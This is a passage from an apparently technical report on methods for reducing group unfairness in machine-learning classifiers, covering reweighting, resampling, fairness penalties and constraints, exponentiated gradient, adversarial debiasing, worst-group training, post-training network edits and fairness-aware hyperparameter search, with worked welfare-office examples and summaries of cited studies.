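The first three gaps narrow but none closes, and the gap in precision grows from 11 to 15 points. Innocent members of A benefit because the office investigates 30 fewer of them. If the flag led to a nurse's visit instead of an investigation, the same change would deprive 30 people in A of a visit they needed and give nobody in B an extra one.

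Ionescu and colleagues measured this effect in simulated medical data, where selection helps the patient and the labels are correct by construction. They generated 3,000 data sets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. In one combination, a minority making up 20% of patients had a base rate of 13.5%, against 10% for the majority. Reweighting a logistic regression cut the gap in selection rates from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points and the gap in the share of cases missed from 10.3 to 2.1 points. But the share of minority cases missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 minority patients. This increase accounted for about three-quarters of the reduction in the gap in missed cases.

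When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its missed cases rose by only 2 points. The difference follows from the formula, which moves the smaller group's scores furthest because the overall base rate lies close to the majority's. The same pattern appeared with five other kinds of model. Overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change. With a decision tree, the minority and majority started with almost equal shares of missed cases, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points.

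### A test on loan applications

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) tested reweighting on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. Alcarva grouped applicants by surname and postcode, as a rough stand-in for ethnicity and social position. With an ordinary logistic regression, the disadvantaged group's approval rate was 0.67 times that of other applicants, which fails the four-fifths rule. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and roughly halved a 16.5-point gap in true positive rates.

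Reweighting lowered the model's AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop means that, out of every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model put about one fewer in the right order. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show a loss of calibration, and a single AUC for all applicants can hide a decline in one group.

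The data come from one lender in one market and are private, so outsiders cannot check them. The published figures are also inconsistent. A ratio of 0.67 and a reported difference of 5.7 percentage points imply approval rates of about 12% and 17%. Alcarva defines approval as a prediction of repayment, and about 85% of borrowers repaid, so a model that approved so few people could not reach the reported accuracy of 78.5%. Alcarva also states that the group was not an input to the model, yet lists a coefficient for it. The direction of the result is plausible, but other lenders should not rely on the exact size of the reported trade-off.

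### Resampling

If a learning algorithm does not accept weights, a developer can get much the same effect by resampling, which means copying or dropping examples until each combination of group and label has the intended size. The welfare office would draw 300 overpaid people and 700 others from each group. On average, resampling gives the same total loss as weighting, but copying examples adds no new information and dropping them discards some.

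Preferential resampling chooses which examples to copy or drop, taking those closest to the threshold first. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared it with reweighting and with uniform resampling, which picks examples at random, on five data sets. The Adult census data show the clearest differences. For a logistic regression, with selection as a high earner standing in for a benefit, the ratios of women's rates to men's were:

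| | Selection rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Reweighting | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| Uniform resampling | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Preferential resampling | 1.12 | 1.77 |

Before any adjustment, high-earning women had nearly the same chance of selection as high-earning men. Every method improved the ratio of selection rates but pushed the ratio of true positive rates well past equality. On Taiwanese credit data, reweighting a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, slightly worsened both ratios. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark on artificial data generated to protect privacy, also found that reweighting mainly narrowed gaps in selection rates and improved error-based measures less.

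Resampling can also fail because the developer balances the wrong groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, even after the sexes were balanced in the training data. The model had learned to associate disease with chest drains and ECG wires, which were more common in one sex's images. Alloula and colleagues built similar shortcuts into four sets of images and text. In their X-ray data, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. They tried 15 ways of dividing the examples into groups for reweighting and resampling, and some gave worse results than no correction. A performance gap between men and women is therefore not enough reason to balance the data by sex.

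### Searching for better weights

The reweighing formula uses only counts, so its weights don't depend on how a particular model responds to them. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, searched for weights with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 for every combination of group and label. It trains a random forest with each set and measures predictive performance and fairness on data held back from training. The best sets lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other available set is better on one goal without being worse on the other. The algorithm then combines pairs of good sets, changes a few weights at random and repeats the process for 50 generations.

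The researchers compared these weights with formula weights and equal weights on 11 data sets, training 1,000 models for each method in each of 20 rounds. They judged each method by how good a range of compromises its frontier offered. Success depended heavily on the fairness objective:

| Performance goal | Fairness goal | Data sets on which evolved weights beat both alternatives |
|---|---|---|
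| Accuracy | Equal selection rates | 10 of 11 |
| AUC | Equal selection rates | 7 of 11 |
| AUC | Equal false negative rates | 5 of 11 |
| Accuracy | Equal false negative rates | 2 of 11 |

Across the data sets, formula weights were not significantly better than equal weights for either fairness goal. Saini and colleagues suggest that equal selection rates are an easier target because a model can approach them by selecting fewer people. In their small example, a model selects neither of the two people in one group and three of the four in the other. After reweighting, it selects only one of the four and still nobody from the first group. The gap in selection rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points, and accuracy stays at 67%.

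The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the evolved weights. The other two methods also produced 1,000 models per round, but those models differed only in their random starting points, while the search tested many different weights. The researchers then drew each frontier using results on the test data. An office has to choose one model before it sees such results, so it should expect a smaller gain.

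Instead of trying many sets of weights, a developer can estimate what each training example does to the result. An influence function approximates how the model would change if one example were missing, without retraining. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, estimate the effect of removing example z on the total loss of group a as

Iₐ(z) = Σ ∇loss(zⱼ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇loss(z), summed over every member zⱼ of group a

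Here ∇loss is the direction in parameter space that raises an example's loss fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Multiplying ∇loss(z) by H⁻¹ estimates how far the parameters would move if the model were trained without z. Multiplying the result by ∇loss(zⱼ) converts that movement into a change in the loss for another person, zⱼ.

The method finds training examples whose removal would help the disadvantaged group more than the advantaged one, lowers their weights to between 0 and 1, and retrains the model. One version gives all these examples the same reduced weight, while the other sets a separate weight for each.

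Yang and colleagues tested shared and individual weights on seven data sets with four fairness measures. With logistic regression, the shared weight cut the gap by more than half in 17 of the 28 comparisons, and individual weights did so in 19. Individual weights raised accuracy on four data sets and lowered it by about a point at most, but they lowered AUC by 4 points on a set of law students' records. The estimates are less reliable for neural networks because the calculation requires a loss with a single minimum. The researchers avoided this problem by applying the calculation only to the network's last layer.

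### When to choose reweighting and how it fails

Reweighting works with any learner that accepts weights, and with the formula, the model is trained only once. The developer needs each person's protected attribute during training, but officials do not need it when they make decisions, which is a considerable advantage where the law restricts its use. If the model does not take the attribute as an input, the correction works through proxies for it. A member of group A whose features resemble those of most people in group B then gets an adjustment meant for B, so the effect on each group is harder to predict.

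A developer who mainly wants equal selection rates may do better with a constraint applied during training than with reweighting. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) compared methods in 16 simulated loan markets, ranking them on gaps in selection rates and true positive rates. When the models trained on all the data at once, a constraint requiring equal selection rates came first in all 16 markets, and reweighting by formula came second in nine. Reweighting may also do little to a very flexible model, because if the model fits every training example perfectly, each loss is zero whatever its weight.

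Biased labels are a more basic problem, because the formula treats every difference in recorded base rates as something to remove. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postnatal depression. If doctors screen women from a minority less often, the records understate that group's base rate. Reweighting then raises the group's scores, which may partly correct the error, but the women whom doctors missed stay labelled as healthy. If the minority's base rate is higher and the records are accurate, the same formula lowers the group's scores and more women go untreated.

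Small groups can produce extreme weights. If the overall base rate is 30% and a group of 20 people includes only one recorded case, that person gets a weight of 6 and the other 19 get 0.74. By a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², these 20 people now provide about as much information as nine with equal weights. One wrong label could change how the model treats the whole group. If the group has no recorded cases, the weight formula divides by zero. Dividing people by several protected attributes at once makes such groups more common. Inácio and colleagues use a version of the weight formula that keeps weights between a minimum and a maximum, which makes the model more stable but preserves part of the link between group and label.

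Weights can also worsen calibration by changing the overall base rate. Kamiran and Calders's formula keeps the base rate at 30% in the welfare example, but a common alternative raises it to 50% by giving all four combinations of group and label the same total weight. The predicted odds of overpayment then rise by a factor of 1.5 in A and 4 in B, so a member of B with a 20% chance of having been overpaid gets a score of 0.5. If the office keeps its old threshold, it will flag far more people than it planned. When Yang and colleagues weighted examples this way, the accuracy of their logistic regressions fell on five of seven data sets, by as much as 8 points.

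The developer can recalibrate the scores afterwards on unweighted data. A single adjustment for everyone can restore the overall average score, but it leaves scores too low in one group and too high in the other. Recalibrating each group separately fixes that, but in a logistic regression that includes the group as a feature, it also undoes the shift the weights produced.

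## Adding fairness penalties and constraints to training

With reweighting, developers learn only after training how the gap between groups changed. They can instead make the gap part of the training objective. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used fairness software, and found that corrections during training were the most common kind. Some of the projects were learning exercises, so this is weak evidence of what banks or welfare offices do.

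### How a penalty chooses a model

With a penalty, training looks for the model with the smallest value of

error + λ × gap

Suppose only two models are available. Model 1 has an error rate of 0.18 and a gap in selection rates of 0.12. Model 2 has an error rate of 0.20 and a gap of 0.03. Their totals are:

- Model 1: 0.18 + 0.12λ
- Model 2: 0.20 + 0.03λ

The totals are equal when 0.09λ = 0.02, which gives λ ≈ 0.22. Training picks model 1 when λ is below that value and model 2 when it is above. Setting λ to 0.22 means accepting up to 0.22 points of extra error for each point by which the gap narrows.

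The developer cannot tell from λ alone how large a gap will remain, because that depends on which models are possible with the data. Developers therefore usually train a model at each of several values of λ and compare the results. If λ is very large, the model with the lowest penalized loss may close the gap by giving everybody nearly the same score.

A penalty can also miss useful compromises. Suppose model 3 has an error rate of 0.195 and a gap of 0.08. At λ = 0.22 its total is 0.213, against 0.207 for the other two, and at every other value of λ at least one of them has a lower total than model 3. Yet an office that could tolerate a gap of 0.08 would prefer model 3 to model 2 because it makes fewer mistakes. With a constraint, the developer would choose the model with the lowest error among those whose gap is at most 0.08, which is model 3.

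### Why the gap in training can differ from the real gap

Training changes a model's parameters by following the slope of the loss, but the gap in selection rates between groups has no useful slope. A tiny change in a parameter usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the gap stays constant until somebody crosses, then jumps. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute for the gap. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes the simplest one, which replaces each yes-or-no decision with the raw score and compares the groups' averages.

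Here is how that can go wrong when the model flags everyone with a score above zero:

| | Scores | Average score | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Two people at 1, eight at −0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| Group B | Eight people at 0.25, two at −1 | 0 | 80% |

The stand-in is zero, so the penalty is also zero, even though the real gap is 60 percentage points. In group A, two people far above the threshold cancel out eight just below it.

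*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) finds that when the stand-in has no upper or lower limit, people far from the threshold distort it most. It recommends a form of sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 1. A standard sigmoid would not fix the problem in this example, because the curve is nearly straight close to the threshold and the group averages would be 0.496 and 0.504. If every score were 20 times larger, with the decisions unchanged, the averages would be 0.21 and 0.79, and the penalty would capture almost the whole gap.

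A model that meets the exact constraint on its training data may still violate it on new people. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that such models tend to leave many people very close to the threshold, where slight changes in the data can bring back the gap between groups. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, conclude that a model can satisfy many of the approximations commonly used in place of the exact constraint and still be "surprisingly unfair".

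Like reweighting, a penalty needs the protected attribute only during training. It does not guarantee any limit on the real gap between groups, which can persist even when the penalty term is close to zero. Developers can easily detect this failure by comparing the groups' decisions on held-out data, using the threshold applied in practice.

### Exponentiated gradient

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems, which avoids the need for a smooth approximation of the fairness gap between groups. Its method, exponentiated gradient, works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights on training examples.

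The developer first writes the criterion as a set of limits. For demographic parity, each group's selection rate must be within ε of the overall rate. This requires an upper and a lower limit for each group, so two groups need four limits. Equalized odds needs eight, because the limits apply separately to people who have the outcome and people who do not. Equal precision and calibration do not fit this scheme, since both depend on which people the model selects.

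Each limit k then gets a Lagrange multiplier λₖ, which is the price of breaking it. The total becomes

error + Σ λₖ · (violationₖ − ε)

A penalty has one price, which the developer fixes in advance. Here the method adjusts the prices as it goes:

1. It starts with equal prices for being too high and too low. These cancel out, so the first model is an ordinary one.
2. It measures how far the new model's selection rates are from the limits.
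3. It raises the price of each broken limit and lowers the price of those with room to spare. The price is λₖ = B · exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θ)), where θₖ grows by a fixed multiple of (violationₖ − ε) in each round and B caps the sum of all the prices.
4. It converts the prices into new weights, trains another model and returns to step 2. It stops when the average of the models and the average of the prices are so well matched that changing either one alone would alter the total very little.

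The welfare office example, with its two equal-sized groups, shows how fairness penalties become weights. Suppose an ordinary mistake adds 1 to the loss. The original model flags A more often, so suppose also that after some rounds the fairness penalties add 0.4 to the loss for flagging a member of A and subtract 0.4 from the loss for flagging a member of B.

| | Cost of flagging | Cost of not flagging | Training label | Weight |
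|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overpaid | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A, paid correctly | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| B, overpaid | −0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B, paid correctly | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The training label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. This resembles reweighing by formula, except that these weights depend on what the previous model did, and the method can also change labels. If the adjustment grew to 1.2, flagging an overpaid member of A would have a cost of 1.2 and not flagging them would have a cost of 1, so the next model would train on a deliberately wrong label.

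For each decision, the final classifier draws one model at random from all the rounds and uses that model's answer. This allows compromises that no single model offers. If the limit on the gap is 0.06 and only models 1 and 2 exist, an office that wants a single model has to accept model 2's error rate of 0.20. Using model 2 for two-thirds of decisions and model 1 for the rest gives a gap of exactly 0.06 and an error rate of 0.193, provided both gaps favour the same group. The drawback is that a claimant whom only model 1 flags has a one-in-three chance of investigation, so two identical claimants may get different answers, and an office would have trouble justifying that to the one it investigates.

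The method must also keep every model for later use, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as impractical for large neural networks. Agarwal and colleagues instead offer a grid search that tries many fixed sets of penalty weights and keeps one model. With two groups, the search has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which they say requires too much computation to be practical. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out that, in the grid search, the difference between two groups can be twice the tolerance, because one group may be above the average and the other below it.

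Agarwal and colleagues prove that the lottery's error is close to the lowest that any lottery over the same family of models could achieve within the limits. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for its weights, which ordinary learners only approximate. On new people, the lottery may exceed the limits by a margin of sampling error. For most kinds of model, this margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times as wide for a group of 100 as for a group of 10,000. For equalized odds, the margin depends on the number of people in the group with each label, so a group with few recorded overpayments gets a weak guarantee even if it has many members. The proof guarantees nothing if the developer sets limits that contradict each other.

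In tests on data about income, reoffending, law students and Dutch occupations, the method removed most of the gaps with little loss of accuracy, although error rose more on the Dutch data. Reweighing by formula often left a substantial gap. Setting separate thresholds also closed the gaps, but sometimes with a higher error rate.

### More than two outcomes

Many models choose among several outcomes, such as a low, middle or high admission score. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the method to these models by setting limits for every outcome. With two groups and three outcomes, demographic parity needs 12 limits and equalized odds needs 36. Each training example gets one weight per outcome, and the outcome with the highest weight becomes its training label.

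They tested the extension on seven data sets with a logistic regression. Results for the version that targets equal selection rates include:

| Data set | Selection gap before | Selection gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | 0.214 | 0.053 | 47.3% | 48.0% |
| Drug use | 0.213 | 0.082 | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Law school admission | 0.083 | 0.018 | 66.6% | 67.3% |
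| Crime rates of US communities | 0.382 | 0.193 | 47.4% | 34.3% |

The correction reduced accuracy only slightly except on the crime data, which have among the most possible outcomes. On those data, a version that targets equalized odds kept accuracy at 44.7% but reduced the selection gap only to 0.296. One of the seven data sets covers wine quality, with wine type as the "protected" attribute, so it tests the algorithm but not fairness to people.

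The researchers also ran the original two-outcome method on the Adult census data, where selection counts as a benefit:

| Target | Selection gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.185 | 0.140 | 83.6% |
| Equal selection rates | 0.018 | 0.269 | 81.7% |
| Equalized odds | 0.095 | 0.042 | 82.2% |
| Both (the extension) | 0.077 | 0.119 | 82.9% |

The first correction satisfied its constraint but nearly doubled the other gap, which a developer who checked only the constrained measure would have missed. Aiming at both criteria gave a compromise on selection rates, but the 0.119 is hardly an improvement on 0.140, since it varied by about 0.09 between test samples. Training the logistic regression took about 2 seconds without a correction and 6 to 10 seconds with one, so the extra computation matters only for large models.

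### Adversarial debiasing

If a person's group cannot be predicted from the model's score, then scores have the same distribution in every group and any threshold gives equal selection rates. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applies this idea by training two models together. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's score. The predictor's training rewards accurate predictions and penalises scores from which the adversary can recover the attribute.

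The adversary's inputs determine which fairness criterion the method targets. If the adversary receives only the score, the target is demographic parity. If it also receives the true outcome, the score helps it only by adding information about the group that the outcome does not already contain, so the target is equalized odds. Training the adversary only on people whose true outcome is positive makes the target equal opportunity.

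At each step, training moves the predictor's parameters in the opposite direction to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Here ∇L_P is the slope of the predictor's loss and ∇L_A the slope of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's parameters. The middle term removes the part of the update that lies along the adversary's slope. The last term raises the adversary's loss, and α sets how strongly.

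For example, a predictor with two parameters might have gradients ∇L_P = (2, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). An ordinary update would reduce both parameters, and reducing the first would also lower the adversary's loss. The projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A is (2, 0), and subtracting it from ∇L_P leaves (0, 1). Subtracting α∇L_A as well, with α = 0.25, gives (−0.25, 1). A step of size 0.1 then raises the first parameter by 0.025 and lowers the second by 0.1, which cuts the predictor's loss by about 0.05 and raises the adversary's by 0.025.

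Zhang and colleagues aimed at equalized odds on the Adult data:

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Neither remaining gap is statistically significant, and accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the corrected model identified two more of the 590 high-earning women in the test data and 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men, so worse results for men account for almost all of the reduction in the true positive rate gap.

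Adversarial debiasing needs the protected attribute during training and a model trained by gradient descent, which rules out ordinary decision trees. The fairness criterion is guaranteed to hold if both networks converge and the adversary, making the best possible use of the model's score, predicts the attribute no better than it would without the score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind their convergence proof fail for most neural networks. If the adversary can detect only linear relationships, the method guarantees only that no linear relationship remains.

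Adversarial training is unstable in practice. The researchers report that a wrong hyperparameter can make it diverge quickly, and that their early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. It helped to raise α in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps and to shrink the step size. Divergence is easy to spot because the losses swing or explode, but a weak adversary is harder to notice because its high loss looks like success. Developers can test for a weak adversary by training a new, more powerful classifier to predict the group from the finished scores.

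### Training for the worst-off group

All the methods above try to shrink a difference, which a model can also do by getting worse for the better-served group. Worst-group training drops the difference and minimises the largest loss of any group. Das and colleagues cite distributionally robust optimisation as an example of this approach. Suppose three models are available for two groups of equal size:

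| | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average | Gap | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Model Y | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Model Z | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Ordinary training picks X. Minimising the gap alone picks Z, although Y is better for both groups. Worst-group training picks Y.

One way to do this is to give each group a weight and, after every round, multiply the weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η sets how fast the weights change. With model X, η = 5 and equal starting weights, B's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 65%. The next round therefore gives more weight to B, and the shift continues until extra weight on B no longer reduces its loss or another group has the highest loss.

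This version needs each training example's group. It minimises the worst-group loss on the training data, within the limits of the chosen kind of model, but does not guarantee equal results. If B's records are so uninformative that no model can get its loss below 0.19, the objective has the same value whether A's loss is 0.05 or 0.18, so A may lose accuracy without any benefit to B. Wrong labels in B have the same effect, because they keep its loss high under any model. In small groups, memorisation is the more likely failure. The developer can recognise it from a low loss on the group's training examples and a high loss on new members. The loss also shows only indirectly who gets a wrong decision, so the office still has to compare error rates at its threshold.

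### Networks that infer the group

A fairness penalty can lead a model to use a protected attribute, even one it never receives and can only infer from proxies. A simulated example from Zhang and colleagues shows simply why this would help. Their predictor had two inputs, the protected attribute r (0 or 1) and a measurement u that was higher on average when r was 1. Ordinary logistic regression gave both a weight of about 0.7. Adversarial training for demographic parity produced 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, where the negative weight on r cancelled the average difference in u.

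Without r as an input, a model would have to estimate it from other features to make the same adjustment. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, show that neural networks do this. They trained networks to recognise attributes such as smiling in photographs of celebrities, with a penalty on the gap in selection rates, and tried 12 values of λ for each of 72 combinations of target and protected attribute. They then tested how accurately a simple classifier could predict the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. The classifier's accuracy tended to rise with the strength of the penalty in 71 of the 72 combinations, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the network's task was to predict whether people had labelled a face attractive, the classifier's accuracy in predicting the person's sex rose by more than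 8 percentage points, to 98%.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers closely approximated its decisions with a weighted sum of two outputs, one for attractiveness and one for sex. They then replaced each person's sex output with a typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30% of decisions for the model with the smallest gap, while retraining the same network from a different random starting point changed only about 7%. Where the penalty had narrowed the gap only slightly, as in one test on smiling, few decisions changed and the researchers could not tell whether the network treated the groups differently.

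The swap took place in the copy, so it is strong evidence about the network's overall behaviour but cannot prove that a particular person would have received a different result. Sex is also far easier to infer from a face than from most benefit files. Lohaus and colleagues studied only demographic parity. They expect adversarial methods that remove the attribute from the internal layers to behave differently, but did not test this.

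The finding matters legally because developers often choose training methods to avoid using the attribute in decisions. US employment law has prohibited different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991, even as a remedy. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network that infers sex and adjusts for it does much the same thing, and that such models are probably unlawful in many US settings. They consider EU law more permissive. The argument is plausible, but it extends a rule about explicit cut-offs to adjustments based on inferred sex.

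### Changing a network after training

Retraining a large network for every value of λ takes a lot of computation, so developers sometimes adjust one that is already trained. A typical network turns its input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and its last layer is in effect a logistic regression on those numbers. To fine-tune that layer, developers freeze the rest of the network and retrain only the layer's weights, using any of the penalties or sample weights already described. In ResNet50, the image network used in Lohaus and colleagues' main experiments, the last layer for a yes-or-no question has 2,049 of the network's more than 23 million parameters.

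Lohaus and colleagues' own correction shows how much a change to the last layer can do. They trained a network with two outputs, f for the target and g for the protected attribute, and then merged them:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ · g(x) + a₂

Both outputs are weighted sums of the same representation, so they combine into a single last layer. The developer then searches for the values of a₁ and a₂ that give the best accuracy within the permitted gap, without further training. On all eight recognition tasks tested, this method found one model that halved the gap between men and women and another that cut it by 80%. Networks trained with a penalty halved the gap on five tasks and cut it by 80% on only one. Accuracy was similar where both methods succeeded. The merged network explicitly adjusts for inferred sex, which makes it easier to inspect but also harder to defend under the US rule.

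Correcting the last layer requires examples with known groups and, for most criteria, known outcomes. Its guarantees are no stronger than those of the penalty or constraint the developer uses. It also cannot recover information that the earlier layers discarded. If the representation doesn't capture the signs of a disease in women, new weights can lead the model to select more women but won't help it identify which of them are ill. A developer can recognize this problem when the gap between groups narrows only as precision falls or as the other group's results get worse.

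Activation suppression takes the opposite approach to the two-output network and tries to remove the group from the representation. The developer compares the network's internal activations for inputs that differ only in, say, the person's gender, and finds the direction v along which they differ. While the network runs, each activation vector h becomes

h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. This deletes the component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. It needs no outcome labels, only matched inputs and access to the network's internals.

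Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (*Fair on the Surface?*, 2026) tested suppression in large language models that recommend films and books. The prompts in each pair listed the same viewing or reading history and differed only in one sentence, which described the user as a woman or a man. The internal measure was the distance between the model's activations for the two prompts. The output measure compared the two top-ten lists, with 0 for identical lists and values near 1 for almost no overlap.

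| Model and domain | Internal measure before | Internal measure after | Output measure before | Output measure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.00108 | 0.000136 | 0.359 | 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.381 | 0.588 |

In the first case, suppression cut the internal measure by a factor of 7.8, by the researchers' calculation, while the difference between the lists for women and men more than doubled. Part of the drop in the internal measure is automatic, because suppression deletes the direction along which the activations differ. The method guarantees only that this component is gone from the layers where the developer removed it. The network may still encode gender in other directions or in combinations that no single direction captures.

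These results cover only gender and two models from one family. Lu and colleagues also list three cases involving race and age, but those figures are estimates. The output measure may have risen because the models became more sensitive to gender, or because the intervention disrupted them so much that any small change in a prompt produced a different list. Deleting a random direction of the same size, or changing an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a developer who tracked only the internal measure would have reported an improvement while the lists for women and men became more different.

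## Tuning hyperparameters and choosing among similar models

Developers usually try many hyperparameter settings and keep the most accurate model, which may have a much larger gap between groups than another model that is almost as accurate. They can narrow the gap by choosing the other model, without changing the data, the training objective or a finished network.

### Equal accuracy, unequal gaps

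Accuracy counts mistakes without regard to whose they are. Suppose the welfare office, whose model flags people for investigation, trains an alternative with different settings:

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid people flagged in A | 300 of 400 | 290 of 400 |
| Overpaid people flagged in B | 120 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Innocent people flagged in A | 120 of 600 | 96 of 600 |
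| Innocent people flagged in B | 80 of 800 | 104 of 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 81% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 10 points | 3 points |

Both models flag 620 people, 420 of them correctly, so their overall precision and recall are identical too. An office that looked only at overall figures would have no reason to prefer either one. But the alternative spares 24 innocent members of A an investigation and subjects 24 more innocent members of B to one.

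Hyperparameters can shift errors between groups because they limit which patterns a model can learn. If a decision tree cannot create a branch with fewer than 100 people, it cannot learn a pattern that holds for only 60 members of a minority. Lowering the limit to 20 may fix that, with little effect on overall accuracy because so few people are involved. But more flexibility does not always help. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021) found in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* that stronger regularisation, meaning settings that keep a model simple, tended to go with smaller gaps between groups.

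They also trained random forests with many different settings to predict reoffending, where being selected is a burden. Accepting a drop in accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 could reduce unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues plotted thousands of models of the Adult census data in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020). One was 0.8% less accurate than the most accurate model but scored 44.8% higher on fairness.

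Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the share of people who received different predictions from at least two models in a set with similar accuracy. On the Adult data, the share was 17% with ordinary training and between 28% and 47% with seven methods for reducing bias. Adding models to the set can raise this share but not lower it, because one differing prediction is enough to count a person. Even so, many people's results depend on which model the developer chose, perhaps for no strong reason.

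### Searching with two scores

The developer first defines the search space, which lists the hyperparameters and their permitted values. It can include more than the settings of one algorithm. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) also varied the type of model and the proportion of fraud cases in the training sample.

The next step is to train a model for each configuration and record its accuracy and its gap on validation data, which the developer has held back from training. Each model's threshold should select the same number of people. Otherwise a model may have a smaller gap in false positive rates simply because it flags fewer people. The results might look like this:

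| Configuration | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| K | 81.2% | 9 points |
| L | 81.0% | 3 points |
| M | 80.6% | 5 points |
| N | 79.0% | 1 point |

L beats M on both measures, so the Pareto frontier consists of K, L and N. The developer then chooses among these using a rule written down before the search. If the rule is to take the model with the smallest gap among those within half a point of the best accuracy, the developer chooses L. If it is to take the most accurate model with a gap of at most 2 points, the developer chooses N. Anyone who writes the rule after seeing the results can tailor it to select the model they already wanted.

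Finally, the developer measures the chosen model once on test data not used in the search. If L's gap is 8 points there, the developer reports 8. Trying the other candidates on the same data until one looks better would turn the test data into validation data.

The developer needs the protected attribute only to measure the gap, so neither training nor the final decisions have to use it. The search also produces a single model that always gives the same answer for the same input, unlike exponentiated gradient, which picks a model at random for each prediction.

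### Three ways to search

Random search draws combinations of settings at random and trains a model with each one on all the training data until the budget runs out. It makes no assumptions about which settings work, but it uses as much of the budget on a poor candidate as on a good one.

Bayesian search uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Perrone and colleagues fit two statistical models, one predicting performance from the settings and the other predicting the gap. Both give a range of plausible values for settings that nobody has tried. The search then picks the settings x with the highest value of

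expected improvement(x) × P(gap(x) ≤ ε)

where ε is the largest permitted gap and the improvement is relative to the best model so far that meets the limit. A configuration with an expected improvement of 0.010 but only a 20% chance of meeting the limit scores 0.002. One with an expected improvement of 0.004 and a 90% chance scores 0.0036, so the search tries it first. Until some model meets the limit, the search ignores performance and looks only for one that does.

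The developer has to choose ε in advance. Perrone and colleagues consider this suitable when the law sets a limit, such as the four-fifths rule, because it avoids wasting effort on models that violate the limit. Cruz and colleagues object that the limit may be impossible to meet and that the developer never sees the results of other trade-offs.

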